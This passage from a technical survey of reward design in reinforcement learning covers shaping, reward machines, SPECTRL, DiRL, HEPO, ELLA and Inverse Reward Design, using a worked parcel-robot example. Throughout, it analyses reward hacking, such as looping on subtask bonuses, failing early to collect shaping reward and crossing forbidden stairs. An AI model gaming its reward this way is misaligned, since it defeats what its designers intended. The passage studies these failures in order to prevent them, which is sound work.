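At Φ = 2 and γ = 0.99, the potential must rise by more than 0.0202 in a step for the shaping reward to be positive. Suppose the designer lets the potential rise from 2 to 3 as the parcel robot walks from the door to the shelf. If the walk takes 20 steps, the potential rises by 0.05 per step, which is enough. If it takes 100 steps, the potential rises by only 0.01 per step, and the robot receives a small penalty for most of its correct steps. Standing still would bring a larger penalty, but the robot can't learn that until it has tried standing still.

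### Direct and potential-based shaping on a running robot

Most early tests used small grids. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared direct and potential-based shaping on a simulated two-legged robot that learned to run at commanded speeds. Every version had the same basic reward, mainly for following the commands, to which the researchers added terms for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned leg joints. The direct version gave the robot these terms at every step, while the potential-based version used each term as a potential and gave the robot only its change.

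All versions reached similar performance over ten training runs each. Potential-based shaping gave slightly higher returns and slightly faster learning, but its more noticeable benefit was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

The researchers then varied the weight of each added term from a tenth to ten times its chosen value. This affected the potential-based version much less than the direct one. With large direct weights, the robot optimized for the added terms and ran worse. The term for an upright body did the most harm, because a running body naturally sways and leans. Direct shaping also had more influence on body height. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct shaping, almost exactly the target, compared with 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping.

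The comparison isn't a strict test of the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term, although the learner used γ = 0.99. They had found training unstable with the correct factor. By the identity given earlier, the omission leaves a reward of 0.01Φ per step, a hundredth of what direct shaping would give at the same weight, which is small enough to explain why the weights mattered so little. For a designer who spends weeks adjusting weights, this tolerance of different weights may well matter more than a modest gain in speed.

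### How the choice of potential affects learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most careful recent test. Their agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a wall or in a strip of lava, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents saw only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around them. The researchers compared training without shaping to training with each of two potentials: the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and the negative of the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Each figure is the average success rate of ten training runs.

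| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 76% | 61% | 93% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 71% | 71% | 89% |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 96% | 93% | 68% |

On the lava grids, agents without shaping failed mostly because they couldn't find the gap. The shortest-path potential leads through the gap, and agents that used it learned faster. The straight-line potential points across the lava and gave no clear benefit. A potential for a composed task has the same weakness if its measure of progress ignores an obstacle between two subtasks.

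The straight-line potential also made agents die more often early in training. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping and 29% with the shortest-path potential. This happens because the potentials are negative but the final potential must be zero, so ending the episode anywhere earns an immediate reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has just begun to learn responds mainly to the immediate reward. Negative potentials are therefore a risk for robots that can damage themselves.

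The poor result in the last row comes from three runs that never learned to cross the wall and went round in loops, although no loop improves the discounted return. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones, about 2.6 compared with 2.1, because a negative potential gives a small reward for every step spent away from the goal. The researchers suspected that this reward caused the loops, so they shifted the potential to penalize those steps instead. Two of ten new runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

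### Making other bonuses safe

Some useful bonuses, such as a reward for discovering something new, are hard to write as a potential. Recent methods correct such bonuses so that the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching, a 2024 method that subtracts every bonus before the episode ends, adjusting the amount for discounting. If the parcel robot received 1 for picking up the parcel at step 10 and the method subtracted that bonus at step 50, it would subtract 1/0.99⁴⁰ = 1.49. The two amounts cancel after discounting, so the robot gains nothing by collecting many bonuses.

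*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduces a correction that doesn't require taking the bonus back later. At each step, the method uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus so that an action that is worse for the task remains worse after the bonus is added. Bahrpeyma reports that on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, this method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than having no bonus. But the adjustment depends on the agent's estimates, which are least accurate early in training, when the agent needs the bonus most.

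## Generating the reward from a formal task description

Even with potential-based shaping, the designer writes both the potential and the task's own reward by hand. The designer can instead write a logical formula that states only what counts as completing the task, and let software derive the rewards from it.

Suppose the parcel robot can reach the shelf either through the door or along a side passage, and must never go onto the stairs. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced a small language for such tasks, SPECTRL, in which the designer would write:

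(achieve *holding*; (achieve *door* or achieve *passage*); achieve *shelved*) ensuring *off stairs*

The semicolon means "and then". "Achieve" requires a condition to hold at some moment, and "ensuring" requires one to hold throughout. They correspond to "eventually" and "always" in temporal logic, the branch of logic for the order of events. Each condition, such as *holding*, is a predicate, a test that is true or false in the current state. The designer has to program these tests.

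The formula has no weights or bonuses for the designer to get wrong. It also works as a success measure, because a program can check any episode against it, whatever reward the agent trained on.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, proposed keeping track of a task with a finite-state machine. A reward machine has a set of states, including a starting state and usually some end states. One rule gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred. A second rule gives the reward function that applies in each machine state. For the parcel task, a simple version would be:

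| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Robot picks up the parcel | Picked up | 0 |
| Picked up | Robot passes the door or the passage | Through | 0 |
| Through | Parcel is on the shelf | End | 1 |
| Any of these | Robot goes onto the stairs | End | 0 |

The agent receives the machine state along with the state of the environment, so it knows which subtasks it has done. One-time bonuses require this record. If the robot drops the parcel and picks it up again, the machine's state does not change.

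A reward machine does not by itself prevent reward hacking. The original parcel reward is also a reward machine, in which every pick-up earns 1 and leaves the machine in the same state. But the loop is easier to find in this form, because the designer can list the machine's cycles and add up the reward for each.

The machine above gives a sparse reward, and Toro Icarte and colleagues tried several ways to speed up learning. One of them adds no extra reward. After each step, the program works out what the machine would have done from each of its states, and the agent learns from all the results. A robot that passes the door without the parcel gets no reward, but it still learns how to reach the door when carrying the parcel. This method converges to the best policy if the agent stores its values in a table and explores enough.

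Another method derives a potential from the machine. The program calculates the value of each machine state as if the agent could trigger any event at will, and uses minus that value as the potential. In an office example, a robot earns 1 for fetching coffee and delivering it without stepping on a decoration. With γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has the coffee and −1 afterwards. An uneventful step earns 0.09 before and 0.1 afterwards, which gives the robot a reason to fetch the coffee. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode, and because the final potential must be zero, that step earns 0.9 without the coffee or 1 with it. The potential doesn't change the best policy, but immediate rewards of this kind drew inexperienced agents into lava in the grid tests described earlier. The derived potential helped most learners on grids and did not help on continuous tasks.

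### SPECTRL

SPECTRL generates the rewards from the formula, whereas someone using a reward machine still has to choose them. For SPECTRL to do this, each predicate needs a degree, a number that is positive exactly when the predicate is true and rises as the state satisfies it better. The degree for being near a place might be 1 minus the distance to it. To combine degrees, the software takes the lower one for "and" and the higher one for "or".

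It then builds a task monitor, which is a finite-state machine that also stores some numbers. These record how well the robot completed each subtask and, for each condition that must always hold, the lowest degree to which the robot has met it so far. An episode that completes the task earns the smallest of these numbers, so a delivery that only just avoids the stairs earns less than one that keeps well clear.

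An episode that doesn't complete the task earns partial credit:

R = a + 2C(d − D) + B

Here d is the number of stages the robot has passed, D is the number in the whole task, and a measures how close the robot came to completing its current stage. C is an upper limit on the size of a, and B is a lower limit on the reward for a completed task. In a simplified monitor for the parcel task, with C = 5 and B = 0, the rewards are:

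| Progress at the end of the episode | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel not picked up | 0 | −35 to −25 |
| Parcel picked up | 1 | −25 to −15 |
| Past the door or the passage | 2 | −15 to −5 |
| Parcel shelved | 3 | Above 0 |

The robot gets this reward once per episode, and the monitor never moves backwards, so repeating a subtask or waiting beside the shelf earns nothing. The 2C term keeps the ranges from overlapping, so a completed task always earns more than an incomplete one.

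This guarantee applies to single episodes, not to averages. Suppose a successful delivery earns 1. One policy delivers the parcel 40% of the time and otherwise fails to pick it up, earning −30. Another delivers it 30% of the time and otherwise gets past the door without delivering it, earning −10. Their average rewards are −17.6 and −6.7, so training favours the policy that succeeds less often. Jothimurugan and colleagues limit their claim that the method preserves the best policy to settings where actions have predictable results, though they found that it also worked well with some randomness.

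The tests of SPECTRL used a simulated robot moving in a plane, with tasks of up to five targets in sequence and an obstacle to avoid. SPECTRL reached a success rate of at least 97% on every task, although one run in five fell short on each of the two longest. Two comparison methods did poorly on tasks with three or more targets, because their policies had no record of which targets the robot had already visited.

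### DiRL

SPECTRL still trains on one reward for the whole task. In 2021, Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced DiRL, which turns the formula into a graph and trains a separate policy for each subtask. Each point in the graph is a set of states, such as all states in which the robot is holding the parcel. Each edge is the subtask of getting from one set to the next without breaking the safety condition.

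If an edge's policy succeeds with probability P, the edge has a cost of −log P. Adding costs is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the cheapest path is the one most likely to succeed. DiRL looks for it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and trains a policy only when the search needs that edge's cost. With invented success rates, the parcel task would go as follows:

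1. DiRL trains the pick-up policy, which succeeds 90% of the time, for a cost of 0.11.
2. It trains policies from there to the door (95%) and to the passage (80%). The total cost is now 0.16 to the door and 0.33 to the passage.
3. The door is cheaper so far, so DiRL trains the policy from the door to the shelf. This succeeds only 50% of the time, which brings the total to 0.85.
4. The passage is now the cheapest point left to explore. The policy from there to the shelf succeeds 90% of the time, for a total of 0.43.
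5. No unexplored point is cheaper, so DiRL returns the path through the passage. Its success rate is e^(−0.43), or about 65%, compared with 43% through the door.

If the policy from the door to the shelf had succeeded 95% of the time, the search would have ended without training the last policy. Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that if DiRL returns a path with cost c, the chance of completing the task by following that path is at least e^(−c). They did not prove that the resulting policy is optimal, partly because the cost of an edge depends on the policies before it.

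"Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications" compared DiRL with SPECTRL, two methods based on reward machines, a method that uses a temporal-logic formula directly as the reward, and R-AVI, which also plans over sets of states. In one environment, a robot moved through 16 connected rooms. In each segment, it had to reach a diagonally opposite room by way of either of two corner rooms while avoiding obstacles. In results averaged over ten runs, DiRL learned tasks of up to four segments, while no other method learned a task of more than one. The training DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the task graph.

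A smaller environment with nine rooms tested planning. The robot could go through either of two rooms to reach a third, but walls blocked the direct path from one of them to the third. Only DiRL and R-AVI learned this task. When an obstacle also made the better of the two rooms harder to reach, R-AVI failed too.

The researchers also used a simulated robot arm with a block on a table. The basic task had four subtasks: get near the block, hold it, lift it and bring it to a goal. DiRL learned this task and two variants with at most 4,000 40-step episodes per edge, or 640,000 steps in total. The other methods were ineffective.

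These comparisons favour DiRL somewhat, because it assumes a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has already visited. Without one, the agent would have to run its earlier policies to reach the start of each new subtask, which takes extra steps.

### Reward hacking on a single edge

DiRL can train each edge with a reward of 1 for success, but the experiments used a dense reward. At every step, the agent receives

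R = (degree of the target predicate) + min(0, degree of the safety predicate)

The degree of the target predicate is positive only when the agent has reached the target, so the agent earns zero or less for every step it spends circling or waiting outside. But as with any step penalty, if failing ends the episode, the agent may learn to fail early.

The sum of the two terms can still reward breaking the safety condition. Suppose the door is 6 metres away, the robot moves 1 metre per step, and the degree of *door* is 1 minus the distance in metres. The direct route crosses the stairs, and its six steps earn −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1 from the *door* term, a total of −9. Two of those steps are on the stairs and have a safety degree of −0.5 each, which lowers the total to −10. Going round the stairs takes four extra steps at a distance of 6 metres, each earning −5, for a total of −29. The robot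 therefore learns to cross the stairs, even though this fails the subtask.

DiRL limits the damage by choosing a path based on the trained policy's measured success rate, which is how often it reaches the target safely, rather than on this reward. The robot that crosses the stairs has a success rate of zero, so the search chooses the passage if that route is available. If there is no other route, the task fails, but the designer can see which edge caused the failure.

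The choice of degree also matters. SPECTRL's example degree for avoiding a region is the distance to that region, which is zero everywhere inside it. If DiRL's reward used this degree, the safety penalty would be zero even on the stairs. The designer needs a degree that becomes negative inside the region.

### Whether earlier policies leave good states

DiRL trains each later policy on the states that the earlier policies reach. Later policies can therefore adapt to earlier ones, but an earlier policy is not rewarded for making the next subtask easier. So the pick-up policy will probably learn the quick grip from the earlier example, which is best for that subtask but not for the whole task.

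Toro Icarte and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. With a separate policy for each direction, the robot ran into each turning point at full speed, overshot it, and completed about 6 laps in 1,000 steps. A single policy for the whole task learned to slow down before turning and completed 9. But separate policies worked best when the robot only had to run forwards through five points and was rewarded at the last one. Full speed was right for every subtask, and each policy had a nearer target to learn from.

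A designer can write a good hand-off into the predicates. In DiRL's robot-arm task, the test for being near the block requires the gripper to be slightly above it and open to about twice its width, which is a good position for grasping. For the parcel, the designer could replace *holding* with a choice between *quick grip* and *careful grip*, but only if they know that the grip matters. The graph would then have a separate point for each grip, and the search could find that the careful grip leads to more deliveries.

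Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, make the hand-off between policies a formal requirement. Each policy has entry conditions, exit conditions and a time limit. From every entry state, it must reach an exit within that limit with at least a specified probability, and every exit must be a valid entry for the next policy. If every policy meets its requirement, the probability of completing the whole sequence is at least the product of the specified probabilities. For example, three policies in a row would each need a success rate of about 98.3% for an overall rate of 95%.

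Neary and colleagues tested this in a labyrinth with lava in some rooms. One policy needed a 97% success rate at crossing a lava room but reached only 88%, so the program switched to a longer route without lava. The system met the overall target of 95% in under 2 million training steps, while a single policy took about 30 million. They note that the comparison is unfair because the single policy did not have the entry and exit conditions. In a version with a rolling ball, the exit conditions also limited the ball's speed to 0.5 metres per second, which would prevent the kind of overshoot seen in the cheetah.

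If the exit conditions for picking up the parcel allowed both grips, the shelving policy would have to work from the bad grip too. It would probably miss its required success rate, which would at least show the designer where the problem was. But Neary and colleagues estimated success from 300 runs with randomly chosen entry states, and a sample like that can miss a rare bad state.

### What the designer still has to get right

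A wrong predicate is more harmful than a badly chosen dense reward, because DiRL uses the predicate both to train a policy and to measure its success. In the robot-arm task, the test for holding the block checks that the gripper is close to the block and open to about its width. It does not check for force, so a gripper that surrounds the block without squeezing it would pass. The next subtask, lifting, should expose this mistake, since a loose grip won't raise the block. The last subtask requires the block to be close to the goal at a single moment, so a block thrown through the goal position would count as a success, and no later subtask would expose the mistake.

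The parcel formula has a similar fault. It requires the robot to reach the door after picking up the parcel, but not to be holding the parcel when it gets there. A policy for that edge could drop the parcel and drive to the door without it, and DiRL would count this as a success. The final condition still requires a parcel on the shelf, so the next policy would have to go back for it. Requiring *holding* throughout that subtask fixes the problem. The formula also leaves out damage to the contents, so no method that derives rewards from the formula alone can penalize it.

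The order of subtasks can also be wrong. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2024) warn that agents may fail to learn the best policy if the structure they are given is inaccurate or incomplete. In their method, the designer only labels the states that complete each subtask. One policy learns to complete the subtasks, and another learns which to attempt next, using only the reward for the whole task. A useless subtask then wastes training time, but choosing it adds no reward for the second policy.

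Language models can do some of the designer's work. In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026), a language model proposes several lists of subtasks, and the program trains an agent with each list and keeps the one with the highest average return. For a grid task that involved unlocking a door, a list of three subtasks (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) did better than a list of five. The environment gave a reward only at the end of the task, so the choice of list depended on whether agents completed the task.

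A vision-language model then judges which subtask the agent is working on, and the language model writes a reward function for that subtask. Agents trained this way learned faster and more reliably than agents trained on the sparse reward. But the method produces only a list of subtasks and a reward, so the designer has no logical formula to check episodes against. Even if the language model wrote one, the formula could still have the faults described above.

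### Tasks that discounted rewards cannot capture

Some formulas have no faithful translation into a discounted reward. Suppose the parcel has to reach the shelf eventually, with no deadline. A slow route takes 100 steps and always works. A fast route takes 10 steps but works only half the time, and otherwise the robot gets stuck permanently. The slow route is better under the formula. But with a reward of 1 for delivery and γ = 0.99, the slow route is worth 0.37 and the fast one 0.45, so the robot takes the fast one. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the robot take the slow route, which is then worth 0.90 against 0.50. But if the slow route takes 1,000 steps, its value falls to 0.37 and the robot takes the fast route again.

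*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved that no choice of rewards avoids this problem in general, even if the rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. For any such reward and discount factor γ, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to reach the goal. The same is true of tasks that require the agent to stay safe forever. Some methods work for every γ close enough to 1, but how close depends on probabilities that the designer usually doesn't know.

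Maximising the undiscounted average reward per step over an endless run solves the problem for both kinds of task, but Alur and colleagues showed that it doesn't do so for every formula. For a task such as visiting a charging station again and again forever, no single reward machine based only on those visits works in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) studies how to translate a wider class of formulas into average rewards.

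For discounted rewards, some algorithms are guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after an amount of experience that can be calculated without knowing the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm has such a guarantee for all tasks of staying safe forever. For example, a robot might have to choose between two corridors, one perfectly safe and one with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident at each step. After 10,000 steps in each, there is a 99% chance that it has seen no accident in either, but an accident is certain if it patrols the second corridor forever.

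With a deadline of 1,000 steps, the same mistake hardly matters, because the worse corridor has only a 0.1% chance of an accident in that time. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) shows more generally that a temporal-logic task is learnable with this kind of guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the agent has succeeded.

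Most of the robot tasks in this section already have a time limit, so these results do not rule out a faithful reward for them. If the parcel has to arrive within 500 steps, the designer can give a reward of 1 for success and set γ to 1, so that the average return equals the probability of success. The agent needs access to the time left and a record of which subtasks it has done. But this reward is sparse, so the exploration problem remains.

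## Keeping final success ahead of the subtask rewards

Subtask rewards tend to be easier to learn from than a reward for final success, but harder to trust. A designer can accept that subtask rewards have faults and limit their influence on training, rather than try to perfect them.

### Why one weight is hard to choose

The usual method is to give the subtask rewards a fixed weight λ:

R = task reward + λ × subtask rewards

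Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) point out in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* that if λ is badly chosen, the agent may exploit the subtask rewards at the expense of the task. Finding a good value usually takes a long search.

Sometimes no single value works throughout training. Suppose the parcel robot's task reward is 10 for shelving the parcel, minus 0.05 for each step in which the robot moves. The only subtask reward is 1 for each pick-up, which the robot can earn repeatedly, and γ is 0.99.

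Early in training, the robot has never reached the shelf, and it picks up the parcel in only one of every ten attempts. Each attempt takes 10 steps, with a total movement penalty of 0.48, and earns an average reward of 0.09λ. Trying is better than standing still only if λ is above 5.3.

Later, when the robot can do everything reliably, delivering the parcel takes 40 steps from pick-up and is worth 6.69 − 1.66 = 5.03. Dropping the parcel and picking it up again every 10 steps, forever, is worth 9.46λ − 5, so the robot prefers the loop if λ is above 1.06. A fixed λ can't be both above 5.3 and below 1.06, so it is too weak for the beginner, too strong for the expert, or both. A one-time bonus would remove this loop, but the same conflict can arise whenever a beginner needs strong encouragement to do something that an expert should sometimes skip.

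A designer could reduce λ as the agent improves, but this could fail if the agent is already exploiting a subtask reward. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses such a schedule for an extra training objective, predicting what the agent will observe next. It weights that objective by 1 minus the ratio of the average return to the maximum return. If subtask rewards were weighted this way, a robot that kept picking up the parcel without delivering it would have a low task return, so the weight on the pick-up reward would stay high.

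Good weights are harder to find when the reward has more terms. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a game character to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They penalised each breach and tried seven weights for each penalty. Only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and still navigated well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did. These were side requirements, not subtasks, but setting several subtask weights by hand involves the same kind of search.

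Having a language model write the reward doesn't remove the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared methods in which a language model writes and revises the reward. It found that most of the rewards were weighted sums and that later revisions mainly adjusted the weights.

### Requiring the agent to match a baseline

Lee and colleagues' method, HEPO, adjusts the balance during training. It trains two policies at once. The baseline policy, π_H, learns from the subtask rewards alone. The main policy, π, learns from both kinds of reward, but has to do at least as well on the task as the baseline:

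maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

Here J is the average return from the task reward and H the average return from the subtask rewards. To enforce the constraint, the program gives the task reward an extra weight α, which is never negative, and trains the main policy to maximise

(1 + α)J(π) + H(π)

After each round of training, it updates the extra weight:

α ← α − η(J(π) − J(π_H))

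where η sets the size of the change. Suppose a successful delivery earns 1, and the main policy delivers the parcel in 30% of episodes while the baseline delivers it in 50%. Then α rises by 0.2η, and the task reward counts for more in the next round. Once the main policy overtakes the baseline, α falls again. In terms of the usual formula, λ is 1/(1 + α), so α = 4 corresponds to λ = 0.2.

HEPO can't raise λ above 1, so changing the weight alone would not get the beginner in the parcel example to move. The baseline policy can help because it isn't penalised for moving and its rewards encourage it to practise picking up the parcel. Each policy controls the robot in half of the episodes, and both learn from all of them.

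Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, including walking, flying a helicopter and handling objects with two hands. Experts had carefully engineered subtask rewards for each task. The scores below measure the task reward, scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the subtask rewards alone. Each score averages the middle half of all runs, so the policy trained on the subtask rewards alone does not score exactly 1.

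| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 |
| Subtask rewards only | 0.98 |
| Both rewards, fixed weight | 0.84 |
| Both rewards, scheduled weight (HuRL) | 0.70 |
| Both rewards, with a task-only policy as the baseline (EIPO) | 0.27 |
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |

HEPO had a 62% chance of beating training on the subtask rewards alone, so its advantage was modest when the subtask rewards were good. The last row is weak evidence about well-designed potentials, because the researchers simply used each step's subtask reward as the potential.

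HEPO's advantage was larger with rewards written by amateurs. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each wrote a reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. They could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward, but had little time. Half of them worked with HEPO and half with a standard algorithm. The researchers then used both methods to train new policies on all twelve final rewards. On a scale where 1 is the result of standard training with the expert reward, HEPO scored 0.94 and standard training scored 0.44. HEPO did better on nine of the twelve rewards.

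Several of these nine rewards had reasonable terms but poor weights. One student gave the penalty for large movements a weight of 1, while the expert reward used 7.5. With the student's reward, standard training scored 0.30 and HEPO scored 1.68.

With the other three rewards, both methods scored zero. In two of them, the distance term had the wrong sign and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. A baseline trained on such a reward never opens the cabinet, so the main policy can satisfy the constraint without opening it either.

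This limit applies to reward hacking in general, because HEPO's constraint compares the agent only with a baseline that may itself be hacking. Suppose the parcel robot learns to drop the parcel and pick it up again within 3 steps. At λ = 1, looping is worth 32.7 − 5 = 27.7 and delivering is worth 5.03. The agent and the baseline both loop, so both have a task return of −5 and α does not rise.

EIPO's baseline is trained only on the task reward, so it can't hack the subtask rewards. But on a hard task it may never succeed, and then it isn't a useful standard. When Lee and colleagues used this kind of baseline in HEPO on three tasks, HEPO did much worse, sometimes worse than training on the subtask rewards alone.

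An absolute target avoids the choice of baseline. Roy and colleagues used multipliers like α to enforce five behavioural requirements at once, and the agent met all five but failed to reach its goal. When they also required it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, it learned to meet all six requirements. Such a target would keep raising the weight on success for a looping parcel robot. That wouldn't help a robot that had never delivered a parcel, because it would have no successes to weight. Roy and colleagues got their best results by letting the success target also raise the weight of a dense reward for approaching the goal. This would be risky if the agent could hack the dense reward.

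Changing the weights during training can also make learning unstable. When Roy and colleagues imposed an impossible requirement, its weight kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. They solved this by making the weights add up to 1. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the speed of weight changes and the stability of learning as an open problem.

### Subtracting the bonuses after a success

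Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, gave an agent a bonus λ for each relevant subtask, at most once per episode, and took the bonuses back if the episode succeeded. If the agent succeeds at step N, its final reward becomes

r′_N = r_N − Σ γ^(t−N) λ

where the sum runs over the steps t at which it received a bonus. The factor γ^(t−N) adjusts each repayment for discounting, as in Generalized Reward Matching.

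Suppose the parcel robot receives 1 for picking up the parcel at step 10 and 1 for passing the door at step 30, and its task reward is 10 for shelving the parcel at step 50, with no charge for movement. The final reward is

10 − 0.99⁻⁴⁰ − 0.99⁻²⁰ = 10 − 1.49 − 1.22 = 7.28

and the return is 6.05, the same as without bonuses. The rule therefore removes any reason to take a detour on the way to a successful delivery, such as the longer route through the door that an ordinary one-time bonus favoured in the earlier example.

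In a failed episode, the robot keeps its bonuses. If it picks up the parcel, passes the door and then stops, its return is 0.90 + 0.74 = 1.64. This is well below the return of 6.05 for delivering the parcel, so delivering is still better. But if each bonus were 5, stopping would return 8.22, and the robot would avoid the shelf because it would lose the bonuses if it succeeded. Stopping and delivering have equal returns when each bonus is 3.68. The limit of one bonus per subtask is also essential, because it prevents the robot from repeating subtasks in a loop to collect more bonuses.

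Mirchandani and colleagues give a general bound that keeps every failed episode below the best successful one:

λ < γᴴ r_H / n

where H is the maximum length of an episode, r_H the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and n the number of possible subtasks. With two subtasks and a limit of 150 steps, the parcel robot's bonus has to be below 1.11. With a limit of 500 steps it has to be below 0.033. In one of the researchers' own tasks, which had 36 possible subtasks, the bound works out at less than a thousandth of the largest task reward. A designer who knows that a good agent finishes much sooner than the time limit can use the shorter time in the formula and pay a larger bonus.

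A bonus that meets the bound can still favour a less successful policy, because the bound, like SPECTRL's guarantee, applies to single episodes and not to averages. With bonuses of 1, a policy that delivers the parcel half the time and otherwise never picks it up earns 3.03 on average, while one that delivers it 40% of the time and otherwise stops beyond the door earns 3.41.

Taking the bonuses back after failures as well would remove this problem. Mirchandani and colleagues decided against it because every failed episode would then have a return of zero, which could slow learning. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) makes the opposite choice for language models that solve reasoning problems, rewarding varied answers only when they are correct and capping the bonus. Because wrong answers earn no bonus, the bonus can't guide a model that has not yet found a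 correct one.

In a grid world with written instructions, ELLA sped up learning on most of the six kinds of task tested, such as putting one object next to another or finding the key to a locked door. It made no difference where the subtasks were about as hard as the whole task, and little where there were over a million possible instructions. ELLA used successful episodes to learn which subtasks were relevant, but it needed labelled examples to train a classifier to recognise when the agent had completed a subtask. Cutting these examples from 15,000 to 2,000 did no harm, but with 100 the classifier was right only 66% of the time and the agent failed to learn properly.

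### Treating the written reward as evidence

HEPO and ELLA both rely on a task reward that the designer trusts. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does not assume that the written reward can be trusted. It treats that reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind, and has the robot act cautiously where the evidence leaves the designer's wishes unclear.

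Suppose the designer gives the parcel robot a reward of 10 for raising the parcel to shelf height, and the shelf is the only surface at that height in the training building. A reward of 10 for touching the shelf would have led to the same behaviour there, as would 5 for reaching the height and 5 for touching the shelf. A new building has a windowsill at the same height, closer than the shelf.

| Possible intended reward | Parcel on the windowsill | Parcel on the shelf |
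|---|---|---|
| 10 for height | 10 | 10 |
| 10 for touching the shelf | 0 | 10 |
| 5 for each | 5 | 10 |

The robot uses the windowsill if it takes the written reward literally, but uses the shelf if it considers all three possibilities and plans for the worst one.

The formal version assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the parcel's height. Let w be the weights of the true reward and w̃ the weights the designer wrote. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals when a robot follows w̃ in the training environment, so that w·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. Then

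P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where β expresses how reliably designers choose well. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, where φ is the feature totals each reward leads to. A true reward is likely if the written reward leads to behavior in training that scores well under it, compared with the behavior the other possible rewards would lead to.

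The robot then draws a sample of likely true rewards and chooses the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. It can take the worst case over the whole path or separately at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version, which is more cautious, much more reliable. Worst cases also need a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path looks safest. Measuring each path against typical behaviour in training worked best.

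In tests of the method, a robot had to reach a target on a grid and preferably stay off the grass. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, but 5% of each test map was lava, which the designer had not considered. In one version, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but on the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. The cautious robot, which used the method, entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. It also mostly avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava detector. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

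Computing Z(w) takes most of the computing time. For every reward the designer might have written, the program has to solve a planning problem to predict how a robot would behave under it. Five weights with ten possible values each make 100,000 planning problems. If each took an hour of simulated training, the total would be over eleven years of computing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations, such as sampling only some of the possible rewards, but planning remained the bottleneck even on their small grids.

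Caution also has a drawback, because the robot avoids good unfamiliar things as well as bad ones. And the method offers little protection against hacks that already work in training. If the parcel robot loops in the training building, the method treats the loop as evidence of what the designer wanted.

Later work has mostly used the idea to help designers improve the reward. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and inferred a common reward from them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) no longer requires the true reward to be a weighted sum, as long as the program can estimate how likely each candidate is. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had the program look for new environments where the current reward was likely to fail and show them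 to the designer, who could then revise the reward. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments more quickly. The reward in those tests was a weighted sum of six features, and the method still needs a simulator or a learned model of the environments.

### What the designer has to supply

The methods differ most in whether they need to measure success during training.

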